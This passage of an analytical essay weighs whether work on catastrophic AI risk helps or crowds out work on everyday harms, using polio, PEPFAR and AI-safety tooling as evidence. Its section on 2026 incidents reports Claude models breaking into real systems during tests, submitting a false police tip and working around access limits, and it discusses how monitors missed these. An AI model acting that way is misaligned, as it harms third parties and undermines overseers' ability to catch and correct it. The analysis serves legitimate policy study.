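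Of the six types of message, those about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. The pattern held across most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed existential risk fourth. This evidence suggests that campaigns about extinction would draw little support away from campaigns against algorithmic job losses.

The results don't divide neatly into everyday and catastrophic risks, though. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality. One weak message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, so the ranking depends partly on how well the researchers wrote each message. Another limitation is that the test measures what people say would persuade them. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom saw losing one as a political matter, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

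Search data suggest that concrete harm can also raise interest in regulation. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the first AI safety summit. They rose in August 2025, after news of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little at the same time. The researchers warn that search figures are volatile, but interest in one AI danger seems to have spread to another rather than displaced it.

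Trippenbach and colleagues advise people worried about catastrophe to campaign on jobs and children, then connect those concerns to broad safety rules. If organisations follow this advice, money given to prevent extinction will also pay for publicity about everyday harms. That would be a useful side effect, although campaigners might stop talking about everyday harms once they had the rules they wanted.

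### Who sets the agenda?

A critic can accept all these findings and still argue that catastrophic risk distracts the small number of people who draft bills, plan summits and advise ministers. In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker said that a "ghost story" was being used to "hijack attention around what is the problem that regulation needs to solve". This is the strongest version of the distraction argument. Surveys of the public can't refute it, because it is about the people who set the agenda, and the public may still be as worried about discrimination as ever.

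The British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is the clearest example. By Grunewald's count, three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle the other harms. Grunewald considers the summit weak evidence of crowding out, because it makes sense for an international meeting to concentrate on dangers that no country can contain alone. His defence is reasonable if the other processes went ahead as before. But a two-day meeting has limited time, and ministers who attend may feel that they have already dealt with AI.

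*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reports the philosopher David Thorstad's related charge that political leaders use talk of extinction to distract from their failure to deal with present problems. Leaders could do this even if nobody's level of worry changed.

Britain's House of Lords called fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords listed near-term dangers including cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material and disinformation.

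That article also criticises the Lords' list. It argues that wealthy parties in the global North decide which fears count, and that a focus on immediate harms, as those parties define them, also fails to describe what AI may do in poorer countries. Allaham and colleagues raise a similar problem with risk assessments that rely on experts and companies, who may miss dangers outside their own experience. The complaint about who sets the agenda therefore applies to some work on everyday harms too. If researchers stopped warning about extinction, people harmed by a welfare algorithm would still need a way to get their case heard.

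Narayanan considered this form of the argument separately from the effect on public opinion and concluded that it had not come true either. He cited cases since 2023 in which people working on catastrophic risk and people working on everyday harms had benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together. Laws are a better test of that claim than opinion surveys. To study the agenda before any law passes, researchers could record how many hours parliamentary committees spent on each kind of harm, and which witnesses they called, before and after opening an inquiry into catastrophic risk. They could then compare these committees with ones that opened no such inquiry.

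## Can tools and methods built for one danger serve others?

On 23 July 2014, doctors in Lagos found that a man who had arrived sick from Liberia three days earlier had Ebola. That same day, the Nigerian government began using an emergency organisation against Ebola that the country had spent almost two years building for polio.

### Polio staff against Ebola

The national polio emergency centre opened in October 2012, in a year when polio cases doubled. It brought senior staff from the government and agencies such as WHO and UNICEF together in one place, under a manager with the authority to act quickly. On the day of the Ebola diagnosis, officers from the centre went to Lagos to set up a similar one for Ebola, and the polio centre's deputy manager took charge of the response.

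*The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola Virus* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) describes how Nigeria's polio programme contributed to the Ebola response. In an Ebola outbreak, health workers must find everyone who has been near a patient and check on them for 21 days. Polio workers already did a similar job, searching communities and clinics for people with sudden paralysis and persuading reluctant families to give samples. In northern Nigeria the programme had tracked its vaccination teams with Android phones, and the Ebola teams adapted this method to record their visits as they made them. They followed 892 contacts and lost track of only one. The outbreak ended after 93 days, with 20 confirmed or probable cases and eight deaths.

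The polio programme could not supply everything the response needed. Nobody had been in charge of health checks at Nigeria's airports and ports, so WHO and others had to write procedures for screening travellers. Rivers State needed a treatment centre, but no community there wanted one nearby. Vaz and colleagues warn that the running costs would be prohibitive for a country without money available, so the polio programme probably saved Nigeria more time than money.

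Most of these researchers worked for WHO, which helped to run both programmes, and they could not observe how the outbreak would have gone without the polio staff. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone fared far worse, but they are a poor comparison because Ebola had spread in Guinea for months before anyone identified it. But the researchers' account is detailed enough to show that the polio staff did much of the tracing. Polio control did not visibly suffer while they were away. Nigeria recorded no wild polio cases in 2015, although the virus was still circulating undetected in parts of Borno State where an insurgency kept vaccinators out.

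Nigeria went on using its polio centres against measles, yellow fever and meningitis. *The role of polio emergency operations centers* (Braka, Adamu and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of renting and operating the national centre and seven state centres at about $5.6 million a year. It also reports the views of 18 officials and partner staff, all with some connection to polio work, who thought the centres had helped most with routine immunisation, measles and disease surveillance, less with maternal health and least with child health. Measles campaigns, like polio campaigns, involve vaccinating large numbers of children quickly, while care during labour requires midwives.

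### Why other countries gained less

Nigeria's experience with Ebola was not typical. Cross-country research published in 2014 found no compelling evidence that polio campaigns had widespread effects, good or bad, on routine immunisation or maternal care. The researchers also studied seven countries in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa in more detail. In many of them, the polio programme had improved disease surveillance and cold storage for vaccines, but these gains depended on policymakers taking the initiative. Campaigns interrupted other services and annoyed the public mainly in districts with many campaigns each year. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when some districts gain and others lose.

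Rodriguez, Neel and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of polio eradication efforts on health systems*, found similarly mixed effects through interviews in another set of seven countries, including Nigeria. Polio money had improved laboratories, surveillance and health workers' skills, but had also drawn attention away from routine services and distorted local pay. They put much of the blame on a decision in the early 2000s to separate polio eradication from routine immunisation at the global level. Some of the programme's defenders had called stronger health systems "a desirable secondary gain", and people are unlikely to plan carefully for a gain they consider secondary. Even when the programme had to prepare to hand over its staff and equipment, some people at the global level feared that planning the handover would distract from eradication.

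In Nigeria, polio and Ebola required some of the same tasks, and the government had the authority to reassign people at once. WHO could also bring in 25 polio staff from states without Ebola. But a district in the middle of its sixth polio campaign of the year would have had few people to spare. AI tools should be easier to share than vaccinators, as long as they suit the new task and their owners let others use them.

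### Software for testing models

The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, software for testing AI models, in 2024. The institute needed it to find out whether advanced models could contribute to dangers such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A test in Inspect has a set of questions or tasks, instructions for attempting them, and a rule for scoring the results. The instructions can let the model use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and Inspect can run risky code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems.

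The same design can be used for dangers other than weapons. To test for discrimination, a researcher only has to replace the questions and the scoring rule. The public collection of tests for Inspect includes BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes. In a typical question, an old man and a young man try to book a taxi by phone, and the model has to identify which of them had trouble with the phone. The text doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the right answer is that it can't be known, and a model that picks the old man loses a point. Because Inspect is free and open-source, a university or a consumer group can run this test without asking the institute.

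The existence of this test is good evidence that the software can serve another purpose, but weaker evidence that it has reduced any harm. There seems to be no public example of a regulator using Inspect to enforce an anti-discrimination law. Few researchers work on both catastrophic risk and everyday harms, so some people who could use Inspect may never have heard of it.

Inspect is also of little use against some of the worst everyday harms. It suits harms that come from what a model says or does, such as dangerous advice from a chatbot, much better than harms that come from how an institution uses a score. The Dutch tax authority, for example, harmed families through its use of risk profiles. An investigator would have needed the families' records and the authority's decisions, which no question set for a language model can replace.

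### Classifiers that block misuse

A misuse classifier is an extra AI model that reads users' requests or the main model's answers and blocks those that look dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic introduced "constitutional classifiers", chiefly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic lists what it allows and forbids, uses a language model to generate many example requests and answers of both kinds, and trains the classifiers to tell them apart. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, names these classifiers among the industry's constructive attempts at existential safety, though its reviewers call such attempts "entirely inadequate".

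A developer could apply the same method to fraud by rewriting the list and generating new examples. The difficulty is that a scam email looks much more like ordinary business than a question about nerve agents does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send ten million messages a day, of which 100 seek help with a weapon and 10,000 seek help with a scam:

| | Weapons | Scams |
|---|---|---|
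| Harmful messages | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share of these that the classifier catches | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| Share of harmless messages it blocks by mistake | 0.1 percent | 2 percent |
| Harmful messages blocked | 90 | 9,000 |
| Harmless messages blocked | about 10,000 | about 200,000 |

A company might accept wrongly blocking 10,000 messages a day to stop 90 attempts at mass murder. It would probably not block 200,000 honest emails to stop 9,000 scams, even though a larger share of the blocked messages would be harmful in the scam case. For everyday harms, a gentler response than blocking often makes more sense. Anthropic, for instance, has a classifier that checks conversations for signs of suicidal thinking and shows the user where to find help. This is a documented use of classifiers on an everyday harm, but it doesn't show that the weapons classifiers led to it.

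Websites used automated classifiers on hateful and sexual posts long before anyone used them to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen. The first version of Llama Guard, a free classifier Meta released in December 2023, covered hate, sexual content, guns, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. A version released the following April added "indiscriminate weapons", meaning chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. A small company that installed the newer version to deal with abuse could also use it to screen for help with these weapons.

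Other tools from content moderation don't transfer as well. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft helped develop in 2009, turns a known image of child abuse into a numerical signature and uses it to find copies, including resized ones. It depends on having the original image. Instructions for a weapon can be reworded in many ways, so a list of known texts would catch very little.

### Watching how people use a model

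Developers also look for misuse in records of customer activity, and their use of this method against everyday harms is well documented. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with regularly reporting the malicious uses it has disrupted, including scams. In an August 2025 report, Anthropic described a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram that used Claude to write messages for romance scams and had more than 10,000 users a month. The report also covered data theft and extortion. An investigator who can link several accounts to one criminal group can use that skill against a fraud ring or people seeking a weapon.

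These cases are only weak evidence that programmes against catastrophe built something others could use, because the companies had commercial and legal reasons to look for fraud anyway. The companies publish the cases they catch, but outsiders don't know how many they miss.

### A false tip to the police

Developers also monitor their own models during tests. In 2026 a mistake at Anthropic became a check on whether this monitoring catches ordinary harm.

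That July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search of its transcripts, the records of what models did. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that contained a fourth break-in. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan found signs of internet access, such as web addresses, in 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other incident as severe.

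A less dramatic test had also gone wrong on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" nearby. There was no such sighting, and the page didn't describe the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The test's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but not filling in forms.

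Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) explains that the company had started its review with cybersecurity tests and left those it considered lower-risk until last. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

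Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups this case with others in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. It also describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Anthropic says that the known cases had minimal real-world impact and that it notified each government agency involved. The impact in Philadelphia was small largely because a spam filter caught the email before any detective saw it. Otherwise police might have wasted time on the tip or suspected an innocent person.

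Monitoring aimed at greater dangers could miss such a tip. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model trying to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly getting onto the internet. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In the Philadelphia case, the model was supposed to be on the internet and did not break out of anything, so the classifier would probably have let the tip through even if it had been running in July.

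The scan of 481 million transcripts had a similar limitation. A program can search for a web address, but a false witness statement looks just like a true one. To recognise the lie, a reviewer has to know that the writer is a language model, which could not have been on that street. Claude could presumably make that judgement if asked to look for false statements to public bodies, but the search Anthropic described was for unauthorised access to other people's systems.

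Still, without that review the tip might have stayed unnoticed in the records. Anthropic began with its most serious cases and eventually reached an ordinary one, so the work on serious dangers did help, though late. The delay may have done harm. Novaknown, drawing on other news reports, says that Anthropic's models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of the 20. If somebody had noticed the police tip in July and stopped every test that could submit a form, the 19 August applications might never have been sent.

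Anthropic blames most of the behaviours on what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). This explanation fits the false tip poorly, because no restriction blocked the model. Where it does fit, small incidents could help researchers who worry about catastrophe, because a model that gets around a database fee may be showing the same tendency that would make a more capable model hard to control.

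Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", according to Bot Mutiny. The incidents found so far can't show how reliable the monitoring is, because nobody knows how many it missed. To find out, Anthropic could hide 100 invented break-ins and 100 invented false reports among ordinary transcripts, then count how many of each the monitors flagged. If they caught 95 break-ins and 20 false reports, that would measure how poorly monitoring built to catch break-ins detects false reports.

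### Incident databases and outside testing

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, borrows an idea from aviation, where airlines and regulators learn from each other's accidents and near misses. Anyone can submit a news report of harm or near-harm from an AI system, and editors group reports of the same event. The database was never limited to catastrophe and mainly covers everyday harms, from wrongful arrests to deepfakes. People who worry about loss of control can also search it for early signs, such as models acting against instructions.

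Its dependence on published reports is a weakness for both purposes. For most of the summer of 2026, neither Anthropic nor the police knew about the false tip, so no journalist could have written about it and no database could have listed it. Laws that require developers to report incidents may help, but only with incidents the developers have noticed.

Outside testing also began with everyday harms, for example in the audits that exposed bias in facial recognition. Governments and nonprofits have since developed a separate practice of testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before release. When the British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Claude in 2024, they looked at biology, cyberattacks, software development and how well the model's safeguards held up. They did not report on discrimination or on advice to people in distress. Access is probably the most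 reusable part of such an arrangement. Once a company lets outsiders test an unreleased model for weapons risks, adding a bias test like BBQ would take little work, but the outsiders would need permission and a reason to run it.

Outside scrutiny can also help before the outsiders find anything. Anthropic discovered the gap in its first search because it was preparing material for METR. But outside testing can also cause harm. All four break-ins happened in tests built by one outside partner, and the AI Security Institute has reported an incident in its own testing of another Claude model. The more tests an organisation runs on live systems, for whatever danger, the more chances it has to hurt somebody who never agreed to take part.

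### Do companies do well on both?

If the same tools and habits protect against both kinds of harm, companies that take catastrophe seriously should also do better on everyday harms. The Future of Life Institute's index makes a rough comparison possible. The institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training, had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. These were the grades for "current harms" and "existential safety":

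| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Z.ai | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F |
| Meta | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The three companies that avoided an F on existential safety also had the three best grades on current harms. On the index's own numerical scale, the two sets of grades have a correlation of about 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. These grades show no sign that attention to catastrophe makes a company neglect current harms.

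But nine companies is a very small sample, and six of them have the same grade on existential safety, so the correlation depends almost entirely on the other three. Those three are large and well funded, which could raise both grades. The same reviewers graded both subjects, and may have graded a company more generously on one because it impressed them on the other. All three companies answered the institute's survey, while four of the other six did not. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud earned middling grades on current harms despite an F on existential safety.

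The "current harms" grade also covers more than everyday harms. It combines public safety benchmarks with privacy, the marking of AI-generated content, the response to serious incidents and military use. Companies also score higher for stopping users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which protects against both scams and weapons. The reviewers finished collecting evidence six weeks before Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to the Philadelphia police, so Anthropic's B-, the best grade in the column, does not reflect that incident.

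Changes over time would be more informative than one set of grades. Researchers could use difference-in-differences to estimate how hiring a team for existential safety affects a company's grade on current harms. The institute has published four editions and kept most of its indicators the same, but this year it added two to current harms, on serious incidents and military use. Researchers would have to remove those two before comparing this year's grades with earlier ones.

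## Did people with other illnesses end up better or worse off?

Nobody has yet made that comparison for AI companies, but health researchers have made it for countries that received money from PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme. PEPFAR's partners hired doctors away from some ministries, but PEPFAR also paid for laboratories that other patients could use, so somebody with malaria or a difficult pregnancy might have gained or lost. Deaths and vaccination rates are the best available measures of the combined effect.

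### The largest comparison

The newest estimate comes from *Assessing PEPFAR's Health Spillover Effects Beyond HIV* (Kates, Crown and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at KFF, an American health policy organisation, and Boston University. They compared 90 countries that received PEPFAR money with 67 low- and middle-income countries that received little or none, using difference-in-differences and adjusting for starting conditions such as income, HIV prevalence and health spending.

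The table shows how far, on average, PEPFAR countries differed between 2004 and 2022 from what the researchers would have expected without the programme. The percentages are shares of the 2004 level. The last column shows how much of each percentage change came in the first five years.

| Outcome | Level in PEPFAR countries, 2004 | Estimated effect | Percentage change | Of which 2004–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
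| Deaths from all causes, per 1,000 people | 10.5 | 2.5 fewer | −23.4 | −9.8 |
| Deaths of mothers, per 100,000 births | 410 | 119 fewer | −29.1 | −14.2 |
| Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | 79 | 30 fewer | −38.0 | −22.0 |
| Measles vaccination | 77.5% | 7.0 points higher | +9.0 | +5.3 |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccination | 78.0% | 8.9 points higher | +11.4 | +7.9 |
| Hepatitis B vaccination | 79.1% | 6.4 points higher | +8.1 | +6.8 |
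| Newborns protected against tetanus | 75.7% | 5.0 points higher | +6.6 | +9.0 |

If these figures are right, the critics of PEPFAR were badly wrong about its effect on mothers and children. Most of the effects were larger in countries that drew up a detailed plan with PEPFAR each year. These countries generally received more money, and child deaths in them were 40.3 percent lower, measured in the same way.

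Bigger effects where there was more money are what one would expect if PEPFAR caused the gains, but the pattern is not regular. *Analysis of maternal and child health spillover effects in PEPFAR countries* (Gaumer, Crown and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by much of the same team, covered the years up to 2018 and split the 90 countries into three groups of 30 by PEPFAR money received per person. For vaccination, the middle group generally showed smaller gains than the other two.

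### HIV deaths inside the totals

PEPFAR exists to prevent deaths from HIV, and every mortality figure in the table includes them, so we can learn very little about other illnesses from the figure for deaths from all causes. Gaumer and colleagues describe an early study that tried to separate HIV deaths from other deaths, using nine countries where PEPFAR had concentrated its money and 18 other African countries. Total deaths fell by more than the estimated number of HIV deaths prevented, but the difference could have been due to chance.

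HIV matters much less for the children's figure. According to Gaumer and colleagues, it caused 5.1 percent of about 4 million child deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2003, and 1.6 percent of 2.8 million in 2018. Annual child deaths from HIV therefore fell by about 160,000, which is only about an eighth of the total fall of 1.2 million. HIV accounted for a much larger share of child deaths in parts of southern Africa. Among mothers, HIV caused an estimated 6.4 percent of deaths in sub-Saharan Africa between 2003 and 2009, which is far too small a share to explain a fall of 29 percent.

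HIV drugs also protect children indirectly. A mother who survives because of the drugs can feed her children and take them to a clinic, so they are less likely to die of diarrhoea or pneumonia. Those children are better off, but their survival doesn't show that the clinic has become better at treating pneumonia.

### Would these countries have caught up anyway?

A harder problem is that PEPFAR countries started with much higher death rates than the comparison countries. Kates and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare falls in deaths per 1,000, and a high rate can fall by more than a low one.

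Suppose, with invented numbers, that child mortality is 80 per 1,000 in one group of countries and 30 in the other. Both rates then halve, and no programme has any effect in either group. The method gives:

(40 − 80) − (15 − 30) = −25

It would show a useless programme preventing 25 deaths per 1,000 births, or 31 percent of the starting level. The real estimate is 30 deaths, or 38 percent.

The actual trends resemble this example. Between 1990 and 2022, child mortality fell from roughly 115 to 40 per 1,000 in PEPFAR countries and from roughly 45 to 18 in the others. The absolute fall was nearly three times as large in PEPFAR countries, but the proportional falls were similar, at about 65 and 60 percent, so the comparison depends heavily on which measure is used. Neither measure isolates PEPFAR's effect, because the period includes 14 years before the programme began.

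Gaumer and colleagues repeated their analysis with logarithms, which compare proportional changes instead of absolute ones, and reported much the same pattern of direction and statistical significance. This is good evidence that the choice of scale doesn't explain the whole effect. It doesn't support the figure of 38 percent, which comes from a model without logarithms.

The study also included a placebo test, which gave each country a false starting date chosen at random between 1990 and the year it joined PEPFAR. Across 500 repetitions, the average effect was close to zero. If PEPFAR countries had just been catching up at a steady pace since 1990, the false dates should have produced an effect too.

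Other checks went less well. Difference-in-differences works only if outcomes in the two groups were moving in parallel before the programme. When Gaumer and colleagues treated 2004 as the start for every country, all their outcomes passed this check. When they used the year each country actually joined, maternal mortality failed it in every group of countries, and child mortality passed only in the countries with the most money or the detailed annual plans. In the 2026 analysis, the pre-programme period starts only in 2002, which leaves little time to see whether the groups were moving in parallel.

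Even a perfect check of earlier trends could not rule out the effects of something else that began at about the same time as PEPFAR, such as Gavi or the Global Fund. Gaumer and colleagues cite a study of 19 African countries from 2006 to 2014 that attributed a reduction in child deaths to another American programme, the President's Malaria Initiative, but found no significant effect from PEPFAR. Kates and colleagues adjusted for other donors' health spending at the start, but not for later changes in it. If PEPFAR countries later received more mosquito nets than the others, their model would attribute the nets' benefits to PEPFAR.

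*Assessing the impact of the president's emergency plan for AIDS relief*, which covers deaths from all causes, acknowledges much of this and says that "the control group is not ideal". It adds that some comparison countries received a little PEPFAR money, which would make the estimates too low. But the amounts were tiny, and the higher starting death rates probably bias the estimates upwards by much more. Child and maternal deaths probably fell somewhat faster because of PEPFAR, but they are unlikely to have fallen by anything like the amounts in the table.

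### Why vaccination is a cleaner test

Vaccination figures avoid the problem of HIV deaths, because treating HIV does not vaccinate anybody and PEPFAR does not provide childhood vaccines directly. Vaccination depends on things a targeted programme might damage or improve, such as nurses with time to spare, working refrigerators and records of which children are due. If PEPFAR had drawn staff away from ordinary clinics, vaccination should have fallen behind, but Kates and colleagues found the opposite for all four of their measures.

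A similar test for AI would need an outcome that programmes against catastrophic risk neither fund nor use to measure their own success. One candidate is how long a regulator takes to resolve a complaint about a discriminatory algorithm.

Vaccination is still an imperfect test. KFF's *Assessing PEPFAR's Impact* notes that PEPFAR's guidance allowed partners to spend money on linking children to vaccination programmes and following them up. PEPFAR may therefore have paid for some of the gain directly, rather than producing it as a side effect of better clinics. Catching up is a problem here too, because the comparison countries already vaccinated close to 90 percent of children against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, and so had little room to improve. Gavi's funding is an especially hard rival explanation to rule out, because it paid for vaccines.

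We can't tell from the timing of the gains whether PEPFAR caused them. Measles vaccination rose by 9 percent of its 2004 level, with 5.3 percentage points of that rise coming by 2008 and only 0.1 after 2018. Kates and colleagues suggest that the gains slowed because PEPFAR's funding stopped growing. But countries that were just catching up with others would also have made their fastest progress early, when many of the unvaccinated children were easy to reach.

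The largest vaccination gains came in PEPFAR's early years. *Did PEPFAR investments result in health system strengthening?* (Luboga, Stover and colleagues, 2016) describes the programme in those years as "focused fairly exclusively on AIDS". This counts against one explanation of how PEPFAR might have helped, its growing efforts to combine HIV services with antenatal care and vaccination, which Kates and colleagues point to. If PEPFAR caused the gains, new money, staff and clinics probably mattered more than any plan to combine services.

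### Studies that found harm or no change

Lee and Platas Izama (2015), in *Aid Externalities*, also used difference-in-differences, but only on African countries. They concluded that the evidence supported the critics of targeted aid. Chagoma and colleagues, whose review covers this study, report that it included 37 countries and found that deaths in the first month of life fell more slowly under PEPFAR. They rated the study's risk of bias as low.

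Newborn deaths are another fairly clean test, because HIV rarely kills babies in their first month, whereas the lack of a midwife easily can. The finding is compatible with a fall in deaths before age five, because a programme could draw midwives away from delivery rooms and still help older children, for example by keeping their mothers alive.

The findings directly contradict each other on vaccination. *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery* (Grépin, 2012) examined HIV aid and other health services in sub-Saharan Africa from 2003 to 2010. In some countries, HIV aid had crowded out childhood vaccination, especially where health workers were scarcest. The aid may also have improved some services for pregnant women, such as blood tests.

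This difference between services makes practical sense. HIV programmes already take blood from pregnant women, so a nurse can run other tests on the same sample. Childhood vaccination takes a separate visit, and a clinic with one nurse may have to choose between vaccinating children and treating HIV patients.

Luboga and colleagues used six years of records from Ugandan districts to see whether patients' use of services other than HIV care changed as PEPFAR expanded. They found no meaningful improvement or deterioration, according to *District Health Officer Perceptions of PEPFAR’s Influence on the Health System*, a companion study of the officials who ran health services in those districts.

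The officials were more positive. They generally said PEPFAR had strengthened the health system through better training, extra resources and closer links between HIV care and other care. Many also said it had worsened the loss of staff to charities, put too much emphasis on HIV and added to their workload. The companion study suggests that officials with very little funding may welcome any large investment, whether or not more patients get treated. Alternatively, the quality of care may have improved without any change in the number of visits. Both explanations are plausible, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on interviews, including those in which managers in Mozambique complained about PEPFAR's partners.

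### Why the studies disagree

The difference in the periods covered is not the main reason the two studies reach different conclusions. Grépin's data end in 2010, while Kates and colleagues follow countries to 2022, but the largest vaccination gains in the longer study came before 2009, so the conflicting findings concern almost the same years.

The choice of comparison countries probably matters more. Kates and colleagues compare PEPFAR countries with poor and middle-income countries worldwide, many of which had far fewer child deaths to begin with. African countries are more alike, so comparing them only with each other lowers the risk of mistaking catching up for an effect of aid. But there are fewer of them, and nearly all had some HIV money.

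But some studies limited to Africa found benefits or no clear effect. Gaumer and colleagues cite a study of 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1995 to 2010, in which three of four vaccination measures improved with PEPFAR but there was no significant effect on infant or child deaths. Another study followed 13 health indicators across Africa from 2000 to 2005 and found no difference in trends between PEPFAR's main recipients and other countries. It may have ended too early to detect an effect, since PEPFAR had barely begun.

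The studies also measure different things. Grépin looked at HIV aid from donors in general, whereas Kates and colleagues looked at whether a country was in PEPFAR. A country's HIV aid can double or halve while it remains in PEPFAR, so the two analyses can reach different results even if both are sound.

The effect may also vary by place, depending on how scarce health workers are. People without HIV seem to have gained in some places. Gaumer and colleagues cite research at 257 health facilities in eight African countries, which found that women without HIV were more likely to give birth in a health facility if there were more HIV services nearby. The title of *Increased utilisation of PEPFAR-supported laboratory services by non-HIV patients in Tanzania* describes another gain. PEPFAR had spent more than $440 million on laboratories in poor countries.

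Patients in other places may have lost out. Grépin's finding about scarce health workers is easier to believe because it fits what happened in Uganda's villages and Mali's health centres. The evidence suggests that people with other illnesses gained modestly on average, but were worse off in some of the places with the fewest nurses. It gives little support to the claim that PEPFAR did general damage to health systems.

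### What happened when the money stopped

On 24 January 2025 the US government ordered PEPFAR's partners to stop work. A waiver in February let them resume treatment and some other services, but many never got their funding back. KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025* puts American payments for HIV at $4.6 billion that year, down from $6.7 billion in 2024.

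This allows a second test. If PEPFAR had been supporting general care, its sudden withdrawal should have hurt patients who don't have HIV. If they had been unaffected, PEPFAR can't have been supporting general care much. But harm to them wouldn't prove that PEPFAR had made the health system stronger. If a charity hires a clinic's only nurse and then closes, the clinic's patients suffer even though the clinic would have been better off had the charity never come.

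Most of the evidence so far concerns HIV care. *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze* (Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2026) analysed PEPFAR's records from 31,628 facilities and community sites. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the number of people on HIV treatment fell by about 1 percent. Over the year, HIV tests fell by 18 percent, and the number of people starting preventive drugs fell by a third. Some of these falls may reflect missing reports, since the records don't distinguish a clinic that treated nobody from one that sent in no figures.

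UCSF's *How U.S. HIV Funding Cuts Quickly Affected Care in East Africa* (2026) likewise reports that treatment for existing patients did not immediately break down at 189 clinics in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania. This is partly because the waiver protected treatment. In South Africa, the government already paid for 86 percent of treatment, according to *U.S. Funding Cuts and Health System Challenges in Community-Based HIV Programmes*.

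It is less clear how far testing has recovered. The Center for Global Development found that it had largely rebounded by late 2025, while the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a health charity, said in June 2026 that services had not recovered (CHAI 2026). The figures from Honermann and colleagues fall between the two. At facilities that reported every quarter, the number of tests fell from 15.5 million in the last quarter before the new fiscal year to 12.4 million in early 2025. By that summer it had risen to 14.2 million, recovering a little over half of the loss.

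The loss of staff was much larger than the loss of patients on treatment. PEPFAR supported 62,541 fewer frontline health workers in 2025 than in 2024, a fall of 24 percent.

### Clinics that had no American money

The damage also reached clinics that PEPFAR did not fund. Schneider (2026), in *PEPFAR pause destabilized South African HIV care system*, describes a survey of 36 of the 519 public facilities that provide HIV care in KwaZulu-Natal province. Lindsey Filiatreau and her colleagues were about to inspect these clinics when the order came, so they added questions about its effects and interviewed managers between January and July 2025.

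Nearly 40 percent of clinics, which served half of the province's people with HIV, reported some disruption. About 30 percent had laid off staff, mostly community health workers and people who entered patients' data. Patients waited longer at 11 percent of clinics. Staff cuts, service cuts and longer waits occurred even at clinics that received no direct American money, and Filiatreau said the disruptions were felt "across the entire health system".

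That claim goes beyond what the survey can show. The survey covered HIV care, so it doesn't show whether a child with a fever also waited longer, though that seems likely where all patients share one queue. The 11 percent figure also depends on only a handful of the 36 clinics in the sample. The survey is better evidence that clinics depend on one another. Patients can move from a closed clinic to an open one, and several clinics may rely on the same health workers to find patients who miss appointments.

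*Measuring the Global Impact of PEPFAR Disruptions*, a wider survey by the American AIDS research foundation amfAR, has a similar limitation. It questioned organisations that received PEPFAR money directly. The 166 that replied, from 46 countries, had closed 1,714 sites and cut more than 16,000 full-time staff. Of the closed sites, 1,010 were public health facilities and 325 were service points inside larger clinics. Closing a public facility could affect anyone who lives nearby, but the survey doesn't report what care patients without HIV lost.

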